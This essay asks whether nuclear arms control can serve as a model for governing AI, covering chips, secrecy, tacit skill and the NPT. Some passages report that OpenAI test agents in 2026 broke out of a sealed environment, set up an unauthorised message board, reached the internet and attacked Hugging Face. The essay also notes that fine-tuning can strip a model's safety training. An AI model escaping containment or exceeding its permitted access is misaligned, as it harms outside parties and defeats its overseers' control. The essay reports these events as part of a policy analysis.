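Controlling chips would let governments restrain AI, but they may not want to. In her essay "Let's think about slowing down AI" (December 2022), Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, disputed the common assumption that nobody gives up such a valuable technology. She argued that people often leave valuable and feasible technologies undeveloped, or develop them far more slowly than they could, and that slowing AI would therefore be less extraordinary than it sounds.

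One of her examples is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators effectively barred human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. AI Impacts has since collected other cases. One is geoengineering, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It would probably be cheap compared with the damage from climate change, but no government has attempted it on a large scale. Another is the challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Thousands of people volunteered for such trials early in the Covid-19 pandemic, but vaccine makers tested their first vaccines by waiting for participants to catch the disease naturally.

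Grace's main claim is only that a valuable technology need not be built at full speed, and a few sound cases are enough to support that. She and her colleagues searched specifically for examples of restraint, so their cases cannot show how often societies hold back. The vaccine case also suggests that societies sometimes hold back from the wrong things.

The objection that none of these technologies offered what AI may offer is harder to answer. A country will not lose a war because it runs no challenge trials. Emery-Xu and colleagues looked at the treaties where rivalry mattered most and found no clear case in which major powers agreed to stop developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The states that gave up biological weapons included the nuclear powers, which already had a better weapon. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile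 defences, which hardly worked at the time. The United States left the treaty once such defences began to look practical.

Grace replies that people exaggerate how much anyone stands to gain from AI, and that the incentive to build it seems overwhelming only if they ignore the danger. If an advanced system has a good chance of killing everyone, including the people who built it, there is little to gain from building it first.

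The earlier example of two countries choosing whether to race can be used to test this reply. In that example, racing alone was worth 4, joint restraint 3, a joint race 2 and holding back alone 1. Assume that any race, by one country or both, now carries a probability *p* of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 4(1 − *p*) and holding back is worth 3, so holding back is better once *p* is above one in four. If the rival races, racing is worth 2(1 − *p*) and holding back is worth 1 − *p*, so racing is better unless disaster is certain.

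A large enough risk therefore gives both countries a reason to keep an agreement, but not to stop alone. It does so only if their leaders believe in the risk and weigh it as heavily as Grace does. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote of "the possibility of existential risk" from superintelligence, and in the same essay they explained why OpenAI would keep trying to build it.

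## The view that the nuclear comparison misleads

Some people who want governments to regulate AI think the nuclear comparison will lead to bad regulation. Many of these critics study nuclear weapons or military technology for a living, and few think AI is harmless. They worry that governments will spend years on an IAEA for AI that cannot do what its supporters promise, and neglect rules that would work.

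### A technology with thousands of uses

Nuclear technology has two main uses. The bomb dominates world politics, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has uses in almost every industry. The political scientist Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn start from this difference in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They expect most AI to be commercial, and much of military AI to be fairly mundane software that helps officers make decisions.

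Critics of the nuclear comparison take seriously the fear that a model could teach an unskilled person to make a weapon of mass destruction, but they consider it unproven. They point out that having more people with physics doctorates also makes it easier for a country to build such weapons, yet nobody regulates degrees as if they were weapons. That is broadly true, although Britain vets some foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects for this reason.

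Horowitz and Kahn would leave most AI governance to bodies that already regulate particular uses or set common standards. Their examples include the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and the International Civil Aviation Organization. A bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan already answers to a banking regulator, which knows more about loans than a new AI agency would.

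Afina and Lewis, who also like the FDA model, would add an international agency inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments but does not carry out inspections. The new agency could be part of the International Telecommunication Union, whose members meet every few years to revise the rules on radio frequencies.

Rules of this kind work best once somebody is using a model for a known purpose, but some problems arise earlier, during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps, in a computing environment that was supposed to be sealed. According to War on the Rocks, the agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for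 the task. No bank or hospital was using the agents, so no banking or hospital regulator would have been monitoring them. The system for regulating medicines could cover such a case if governments copied all of it, because American drug companies need permission before they begin testing a new drug on people.

### Chips and uranium

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that its holders can keep from others. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel whose members sell nuclear goods to countries that want energy and refuse those that want weapons. This works only if the refused countries cannot get the goods elsewhere.

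They doubt that chips can play this role for long, partly because of smuggling, foreign competition and better methods, which also worry Belfield. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China. A government also has less reason to stockpile the restricted chips if open-weight models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies.

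Part of this contrast is overstated. Uranium is about as common in the earth's crust as tin, although AI Frontiers describes the nuclear inputs as finite raw materials found in a few places. Enriching it is the difficult part, because it requires specialised machinery that only some countries can make and that smugglers have also traded. In that respect, chips resemble enrichment machinery more than Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge. Their point about open-weight models is much harder to answer, because unenriched uranium cannot be used to make even a slightly less effective atomic bomb.

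Like Buchanan, they think export controls gain time. This is an argument for steering AI, although they reject the idea that the controls could contain it.

Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in what a country gains from having them. Even an old and crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner, which is why Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. An old AI model changes very little, because the advantage depends on how good a country's AI is compared with everyone else's. A list of countries that "have AI" would therefore be of little use. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave the first country to build it a lasting lead, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

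If the value of AI lies in being ahead, keeping a rival two years behind is useful even if the rival never stops. That reasoning doesn't apply to terrorism, because a model either can or cannot help someone make a dangerous virus, and one that can does not become safer when a better model appears. Nuclear thinking, which focuses on who has the technology at all, fits that danger better than Horowitz and Kahn suggest.

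### The line between peaceful and military use

In *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024), Klyman and Piliero accept that chips resemble fissile material and that governments could use them to limit who builds the most capable models. But they argue that nuclear controls also rely on a sharp line between civilian and military work, which AI lacks. A country can run power stations on imported fuel without enriching uranium to weapons grade or extracting plutonium. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, through which it aims to keep its partners on the civilian side of that line.

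An AI model has no equivalent of weapons-grade enrichment. The same system that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist design a nerve agent, and one that writes marketing emails can write propaganda. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can often undo this training cheaply by training the model a little more on harmful examples. Outsiders cannot retrain a closed model unless its developer lets them or somebody steals the weights, so Klyman and Piliero go too far when they conclude that even companies with closed models can offer few assurances.

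Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, disputes the nuclear half of the contrast. According to *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disagreements about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Governments, lawyers and engineers drew it through long negotiation, and often settled for controls that states would accept rather than the most reliable ones.

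The physics supports her. About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. A plant that kept all seven would have to remove about 845 of the other atoms to make power-station fuel that is 4.5 per cent uranium-235, and fewer than 150 more to reach 90 per cent, which is weapons-grade. Real plants lose some uranium-235, but by the usual engineering measure, making power-station fuel still takes about three-quarters of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium. The same centrifuges can do both jobs. Extracting plutonium also has a civilian use, since France recycles it into reactor fuel.

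So the absence of a natural line does not rule out an agreed one. But nuclear negotiators could work with percentages and kilograms, which inspectors can measure. The obvious measure for AI is training compute, which indicates roughly how capable a model is but not how people will use it. Tests of dangerous abilities come closer to measuring the risk, although a model that passes every test for helping chemists may also help a poisoner most.

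Klyman and Piliero would therefore put more effort into restraining behaviour. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking, though neither country gave up the ability to hack. They could make a similar pledge about using AI in influence operations. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for how American and Soviet warships behaved near each other, could be a model for a duty to warn the other side about AI accidents or the start of a large training run. The Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, and Klyman and Piliero would like the same rule for AI companies. At home, companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced system in a secure facility before releasing it, much as laboratories do with dangerous pathogens.

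Agreements like these can outlast changes in technology because they do not depend on any particular machine, but they can also be easy to break. Chinese commercial hacking seems to have fallen after the 2015 pledge, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating it. A duty to announce large training runs would work better if the other side could check compliance, which again means tracking chips and data centres. On this point Klyman and Piliero are close to Belfield, who also wants developers to give notice of large training runs.

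### Who is in charge

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and still control the technology. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (2026), the *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval translated, makes this difference one of its main objections to the comparison. Private developers have strong commercial reasons to move quickly, and they move faster than governments can regulate them.

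Private ownership does not necessarily prevent government control. Companies own most American nuclear power stations, and a federal commission licenses and inspects them. But a 1946 law made the government the sole owner of fissile material in the country, and companies could not own any until 1964. The government could therefore set terms before companies owned any of the material, whereas a government that wants to control AI has to impose terms on companies that already own the models.

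Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who writes about nuclear weapons, finds the same difference when she compares the people giving the orders. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a model that might harm a great many people. She thinks the comparison is useful for showing how much depends on one person, but misleading about what happens if that person behaves badly. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while the head of an AI company answers mainly to investors.

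Gibbons then turns to what the American military calls "surety", which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Armies guard warheads and fit them with systems to prevent unauthorised use, whereas AI companies earn money by getting their models to as many users as possible. She credits the companies with some caution, such as OpenAI's delay in releasing its most advanced model. But she argues that if AI is as dangerous as some experts claim, developers should look after it as carefully as armies look after warheads, and she doubts that this is still possible.

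Her remedies are stricter than most other critics'. She wants binding rules for every developer, more secure test environments and strict limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and she thinks governments may also have to delay the release of more capable models. In War on the Rocks she presents the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AI is harder to contain than a warhead. Someone who accepts that could conclude that the nuclear comparison makes AI look too easy to manage, and that developers should face tighter controls than a nuclear model would provide.

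### How well nuclear controls worked

The *Foreign Affairs* essay supports its warning about disputed nuclear successes by pointing out that several governments gave up their weapons programmes because of cost or American pressure rather than inspectors. Luck is also a large part of why there has been no nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officers planned an invasion of the island without knowing how many nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had there. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters that went to protect it carried nuclear weapons. By Minval's account, Washington and Moscow were one or two decisions away from nuclear war.

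Afina and Lewis rate the inspectors much more highly. They call the IAEA's safeguards "extraordinarily successful", with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception, and attribute much of this success to the traces that nuclear materials leave behind. These two objections to the comparison are in tension. AI's lack of similar traces is a grave problem if nuclear controls worked because inspectors could find plutonium. It matters less if the controls worked mainly because of money and diplomatic pressure, since governments can also put pressure on a country that wants chips.

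Afina and Lewis also wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that talk of one was distracting from existing harm to minorities and people in poorer countries. Escapes from test environments in 2026 have made loss of control less hypothetical, although the *Foreign Affairs* essay notes that they have so far caused no large-scale damage.

Röhrlich warns against simplifying the history of nuclear governance in any direction. The founders of the nuclear order were as uncertain about the future as policymakers are about AI now, and several of them thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading. The first international nuclear authority was created more than a decade after the war. President Eisenhower proposed it to limit the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear technology respectable and to claim American leadership. It would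 be naive to assume that companies proposing an IAEA for AI have purer motives.

LaRoche and Panda (2026), in the nuclear policy podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, draw on the same eight decades to argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. They say this was also true of nuclear weapons.

### Preparing for misuse

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, object to using both the aim and the methods of nuclear controls for AI. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue against nonproliferation, by which they mean any policy that tries to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licensing developers or banning open-weight models. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society so that misuse does less damage.

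Their standard example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks someone into giving away a password. A model cannot easily refuse to write such emails, because a convincing one looks exactly like an ordinary message from a bank. The effective defences are outside the model, in spam filters, browser warnings and login systems that require more than a password, and they also work against fraudsters who write their own emails.

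Narayanan and Kapoor add that restriction can make society more fragile. A little arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows how. The expected number of successful attacks is roughly

attacks ≈ N × m × f

where N is the number of people who can use a dangerous model, m is the share of them who attempt an attack, and f is the share of attempts that get past the defences. With 10,000 users, of whom one in 1,000 attempts an attack and half succeed, there are 5 successful attacks. Cutting the number of users to 1,000 reduces this to 0.5, and so does improving the defences until only one attempt in 20 succeeds. But if somebody then leaks the weights and the number of users returns to 10,000, the country that relied on restriction is back to 5 attacks, or 10 if it had let its defences lapse altogether. The country with better defences still expects 0.5.

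The case against restriction is incomplete, because by the same arithmetic a country that combined restriction with better defences would expect only 0.05 attacks. For fraud, good defences may be enough, since a society can survive a few successful attacks and learn from them. But a single engineered pandemic could kill millions, and nobody knows how to make defences against one ten times better in a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor can be relatively relaxed about this partly because they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. People who expect much faster progress have more reason to want restrictions while defences improve.

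Developers have already tried combining restricted access with better defences. Gibbons mentions that Anthropic at first shared its Claude Mythos 5 model with only a limited group, so that its members could repair weaknesses in their software before others could exploit them. The plan did not require the restriction to be permanent.

### What the comparison can still teach

The main finding of Hatz's review of 43 works is that a comparison can be useful even if the two things are not much alike. She accepts most of the differences the critics list but finds that few scholars simply want to transfer a nuclear policy to AI. Scholars also draw concepts, warnings and options from the nuclear record.

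Some of the concepts come from the study of arms races. Stafford and colleagues, whose work is among the 43, combined a model of an arms race with a model of companies racing for a patent. They found that spending on safety can *increase* the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner. The result assumes competitors and a dangerous product, but no material like plutonium.

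The failures of nuclear control are useful as warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to take the same view of any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead.

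The differences between nuclear technology and AI can be informative too. The United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and Klyman and Piliero want the United States and China to find an equivalent for AI. Jeffrey Ding's study of such exchanges suggests that the more complicated a safety technology is, the more the two sides must trust each other, because explaining it properly means revealing secrets. That is discouraging for AI, but useful to know before negotiations begin.

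Hatz also argues that ambitious proposals, such as giving an international organisation control of AI, cannot be dismissed as unthinkable, because serious people discussed doing the same with atomic energy between 1944 and 1951. Her review is better evidence of how scholars use the nuclear comparison than of how often it misleads them, because she included only works that set out to draw lessons from it.

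The nuclear record can also make other ambitious ideas respectable. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI. Gibbons, who thinks this framing is misdirecting policy, recalls the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on uranium bombs. Einstein later called signing it his greatest regret. By 1942 the German army had stopped treating a bomb as a realistic wartime project. Allied investigators found good evidence of this in late 1944, but the Manhattan Project continued. A politician who calls for a Manhattan Project for AI may repeat the assumption behind the original, that the other side is racing just as hard.

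### Six questions

The disagreement between the three views comes down to six questions, most of which the historical record can help to answer.

1. Is knowledge enough? Andreessen's argument needs anyone who understands a technology to be able to build it, or nearly so. Belfield's needs a large gap between understanding and building.

2. Why have nuclear weapons spread so little? People who credit inspections and scarce materials have a model to copy. If the real causes were cost, alliances and American pressure, copying the IAEA would reproduce the less important part.

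3. Can the law bind code? Horowitz's slogan about outlawing mathematics suggests that it cannot. The other two views assume that it can bind at least the companies that train and sell models, though perhaps not everyone who downloads one.

4. Does restraint last without inspection? Klyman and Piliero hope that promises about behaviour can do much of the work, whereas Altman wants inspectors.

5. Does AI have an input that inspectors can count? Belfield says that it does, in the form of advanced chips. Michael Horowitz and Kahn say that chips are too easy to smuggle, replace or do without.

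6. Can rivals agree? Miotti thinks fear of superintelligence will be enough to persuade them, while many of those who call AI uncontrollable expect at least one government to keep going whatever it has signed.

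## Nuclear knowledge: secrecy, leaks and lost skills

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He patented it the next year and transferred the patent to the British Navy to keep it secret. According to the historian Spencer Weart, for more than five years Szilard was the only person who concentrated on the problem. He was right to guard the idea if knowing how a weapon works is enough to have one.

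In January 1939, physicists learned that German chemists had split the uranium atom. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts only two people who had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in the previous six years, Szilard and a Soviet physicist who made little of it. Within about a week of the news, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently.

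### Szilard's campaign

Szilard, by then in New York, asked physicists in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on the subject. He recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

Fermi agreed to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie, in Paris, refused. Smyth's official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes his refusal to a letter sent to an American journal before everyone in the United States had joined the agreement. Ord notes that Joliot-Curie also wanted to publish his own discoveries. On 22 April 1939 his team published measurements showing that a chain reaction was feasible. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and set up a secret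 project.

Katja Grace investigated how much Szilard achieved. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her conclusions, the French paper caused several governments to start nuclear weapons programmes. They might have started soon anyway, given how quickly three physicists had seen the possibility.

The campaign did better in 1940. Szilard persuaded Fermi to withhold a finding that graphite would work in a reactor, and another physicist to withhold a paper on using plutonium. German researchers later gave up on graphite because of a mistaken measurement, which Fermi's result could have revealed. In the spring of 1940, American scientists also set up a committee to which journal editors could send papers that might be too sensitive to publish. It had no legal power, but Smyth considered it very successful.

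Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, given what people could have known at the time. But they may have made little practical difference, because the project fell far behind the American one for other reasons.

Secrecy also revealed information, because Soviet physicists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb when the names of prominent scientists disappeared from the journals. But they overlooked a 1940 American article announcing the discovery of neptunium, an element that decays into plutonium. They found it only three years later, after spies had drawn their attention to plutonium.

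### Spies

In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, gave the Soviet Union a summary of Britain's bomb research, around the time American scientists received it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, where the American bombs were designed, later gave the Soviets a detailed description of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. By one Soviet estimate, the stolen material totalled 10,000 typed pages. Ben Horowitz's complaint that the Soviet Union got the American design "part for part" is therefore close to the truth.

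Ord reports that historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet nuclear project one to two years. The head of the project thought that uranium seized in Germany had brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year. By these rough estimates, the seized uranium saved nearly as much time as one of the most successful spy operations in history.

Ord finds that key ideas leaked from the American and British projects between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He concludes that AI developers cannot plan to leave safety work until just before a powerful system is finished, because rivals would be too close behind. He admits that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including many foreign communists willing to spy without pay, but he suspects that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers today.

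The US Army itself published a good deal about the bomb project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected scientists to talk after the war and wanted to make clear what they could and could not discuss. So he released Smyth's history of the project three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The first edition mentioned a problem that can stop a reactor working, and the second left it out. Soviet readers compared the editions sentence by sentence and realised that the missing passage must be important.

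### Born secret

In the United States, information normally becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the 1954 Act that replaced it, however, some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this would apply even to a Princeton undergraduate who worked out the information independently.

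The 1946 Act covered the making and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to generate power. The Atomic Energy Commission could release anything it judged safe, and Congress told it to encourage the exchange of scientific information.

If an official told Andreessen that the government had classified whole areas of physics, the official was exaggerating, because most nuclear physics remained public. In 1949, for example, Maria Goeppert Mayer published work on the structure of the nucleus that later won her a Nobel Prize. The claim is closer to the truth for some applied research. The government kept its work on fusion power secret until 1958, but its scientists continued the research during that time.

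A president could not easily make AI research secret by decree. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a statute protects nuclear weapons designs, but most other secrets depend on executive orders. Those orders cover information that the government owns, produces or controls. Patents are an exception, since officials can order private inventors to keep their applications secret, as they did with some cryptographers in the 1970s. The government would probably need a new law from Congress to classify a company's own AI research more generally, and that law would have to survive a free-speech challenge.

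### Bombs on paper

In 1964 Lawrence Livermore, America's second nuclear weapons laboratory, began the Nth Country Experiment to test how much protection secrecy gave. It asked young physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* says that the laboratory chose them because they knew nothing about such weapons. They could read anything in an ordinary library, including material that President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme had made public. When they wanted to test something, they described the test in writing, and an intermediary took it to anonymous weapons designers, who calculated the result.

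The experiment ended in 1967, after about three person-years of work. The public version of the official report has large parts blacked out, but the laboratory's experts apparently judged the design credible. The physicists later recalled hearing that a bomb built from it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

This is good evidence that secrecy could not keep competent physicists from designing a weapon. It is weaker evidence that they could have made one, because nobody built the device and they had no fissile material. Experienced designers also told them how their tests would have turned out, which is help a small country would lack.

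John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper in 1976, also from public information. He wanted to show that the government should guard plutonium better, because almost any intelligent person could do what he had done.

Three years later, the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing similar information. Howard Morland, a journalist, had interviewed scientists and officials for an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued in *United States v. Progressive* that, even if each fact was public, Morland had combined them in a way nobody had published before. In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped publication while the case continued.

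That September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by the amateur researcher Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case because it had little left to protect, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule was constitutional.

### Skills that nobody wrote down

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons can, to some extent, be un-invented. Even if students can design a bomb on paper, building one depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and from one another, as a child learns to ride a bicycle. If weapons designers retire without training successors, their skill disappears with them, and anyone who wants it back has to repeat much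 of the original work.

Mackenzie and Spinardi draw some of their evidence from Los Alamos. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the newspaper version of their argument, recounts that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Half a century later, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines but insisted that these could not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States.

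Other evidence comes from the countries that built the bomb later. The following dates are from the book version, MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*.

| Country | Start of programme | First test | Years | Tried to copy an earlier design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Apparently not |
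| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No |

Even with Fuchs's documents, the Soviet team had to repeat the American calculations and experiments. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, and officials wanted to know why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number.

Britain had an even better start, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They could list the parts of the bomb but often did not know how to make them. An early plan for Britain's atomic research centre allowed for fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and had given up trying to copy the American bomb exactly.

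Designs and equipment cannot fully replace experience. American officials said that Pakistan received a complete, tested bomb design from China and still took several years to master part of it. One of them reportedly remarked that having a "cookbook design" does not mean you can make a cake on the first try. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq bought specialised furnaces, presses and measuring equipment from Western companies but still lacked people with the right skills. This was not the only cause of delay, since Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981.

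The dates are weaker evidence than they look, as MacKenzie acknowledges, because each country had to produce fissile material as well as design a weapon. According to Ord, the uranium and plutonium plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's spending, while Los Alamos, where the weapons were designed, accounted for 4 per cent. A country that took five years to build its first bomb may have spent most of that time waiting for plutonium.

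The test record also partly conflicts with the argument. Livermore could use American fissile material and consult experienced colleagues, yet its first two tests, in 1953, failed so badly that one left its tower standing. Countries that started later all seem to have succeeded in their first tests. MacKenzie admits that this counts against a strong version of the argument. Livermore's failures do not show that an established type of bomb is hard to make, because the laboratory was trying something new.

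A further objection is that anyone reinventing nuclear weapons would already know that they can be built. Dave Dobson, a physicist in the Livermore experiment, said that his team's big advantage over Fermi and Teller was that "we knew it could work". During the war, governments hesitated to spend huge sums on a weapon that might prove impossible. Ord compares their position to an auction in which every bidder pays and only a high enough bid wins anything. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme at once. Even if all the designers died, people would probably still remember that nuclear weapons work.

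MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this and do not claim that un-invention would be complete. They also accept that people could learn some of the skills in the nuclear power industry, and that a group with stolen fissile material might build a crude device by taking shortcuts. They claim that lost skills would slow a government rebuilding its arsenal after a long break, so that it would need years and other countries might catch it in time. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, makes a similar point about countries that have never had the bomb. Other governments can act while these countries acquire the skills.

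### Fogbank

The United States lost some of this knowledge itself. The W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles, contains a secret material codenamed Fogbank. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s and later closed the production facility. When it decided to refurbish the warheads, it found that it no longer knew how to make the material.

GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, reported in March 2009 that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, had kept few records of how to make Fogbank, and that almost everyone who knew how had retired or left. The NNSA spent $69 million on the problem, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

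According to a later Los Alamos account, written records might not have been enough to remake Fogbank. The original process depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The original makers did not know that the impurity mattered, and modern purification removed it.

Some dispute that the Fogbank episode was mainly about lost skill. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blames bad management, and GAO found that the NNSA had planned for the risk but failed to carry out the plan properly. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* adds that people had used the trouble with Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads, when the old ones needed only more attention to restarting production.

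Both explanations can be true. The NNSA lost the skill within about two decades, then recovered it at a cost that was small for a nuclear weapons programme. But it had money, laboratories and old warheads to study. A country that no longer had these would probably take much longer. For this reason, *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills and institutions.

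### AI models and tacit knowledge

Training a frontier model also takes skill that research papers do not fully convey. Engineers have to choose and clean the data, keep thousands of chips working together and recognise when a training run is going wrong. AI companies pay large sums to hire experienced researchers from one another, which suggests that the papers alone are not enough.

Running a finished AI model takes far less expertise than training it, because the file of weights contains the results of its makers' skill. MacKenzie describes how skills disappear into "black boxes", machines that do what people once had to learn to do. Iraq could buy such machines but still needed skilled people to build a weapon with them. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union instructions for making a bomb, whereas someone who steals or downloads model weights gets the finished model and can copy it.

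People could go on using existing AI models even if every AI researcher retired. The need for tacit knowledge may therefore slow down those who want to train a new frontier model, but it does little to stop existing models from spreading. This barrier may be temporary, because AI can help engineers write the code to train its successor, whereas a nuclear weapon cannot help them design another. Developers also show their rivals what is possible whenever they release a model with a new ability.

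The born-secret rule could still apply to what a model produces. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives someone instructions for a nuclear weapon may be communicating secret data, even if it assembled the instructions from public sources, as Morland did. Perhaps only the answers are secret if a developer can reliably filter them. But if anyone can download the weights and extract the information, the weights might be "born secret" too, and the government could ask a court to block their release.

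The law punishes people who intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that the data will be used for that purpose. Zhang and Henderson think a developer that has publicly warned about such dangers might find it hard to deny that it had reason to believe this. Their claim of a "high chance" of liability seems too confident, since their main precedent is a temporary order from one judge in a case the government abandoned. They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets. Even on their reading, the rule covers only nuclear information, so it would not let the government classify AI research in general.

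### What would settle the question

The cleanest test for nuclear weapons would be to give fissile material to competent engineers with no weapons experience and see how long they took to build a bomb. No responsible government would do this, and the historical record is no substitute, because nearly every country had to make its own material while learning to use it.

A similar test for AI would be expensive but possible. A government could give plenty of chips, data and every published paper to a capable team whose members had never worked at a leading laboratory and had no access to existing models. It could then measure how long the team took to match a model that the leading laboratories had finished a year earlier. If the team took several years, skill would be a serious barrier. If it took a few months, the government could repeat the test with a tenth of the chips. Success in the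 second test would be strong evidence for Andreessen's side, while failure would suggest that chips matter more than skill. New AI companies already provide a rough version of the test, but they usually hire people from older ones and learn from models that others have released.

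## Why only nine states have nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. In 1970 there were five declared nuclear powers, and Israel was probably a sixth. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026) lists nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they had about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026.

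The young physicists at Livermore could design a plausible bomb from library books, so ignorance does not explain why so few states have one. But the gap between Kennedy's 25 and the actual nine is a poor measure of what controls achieved. Kennedy was describing what might happen "unless we are successful", and he had a reason to dwell on the worst case because he was defending his test ban talks. Many countries that could have built a bomb did not want one. Crediting the controls with the difference requires evidence that governments wanted the bomb and that the controls stopped them.

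### The bargain

Under the NPT, the five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep nuclear weapons but must not help anyone else get them. The other members agree to go without nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate on "effective measures relating to cessation of the nuclear arms race" (quoted in ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility*, 2026). The treaty sets no deadline for those negotiations to succeed.

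Many governments without nuclear weapons thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was unfair. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. Even France and China, which the treaty allowed to keep their weapons, did not join until 1992.

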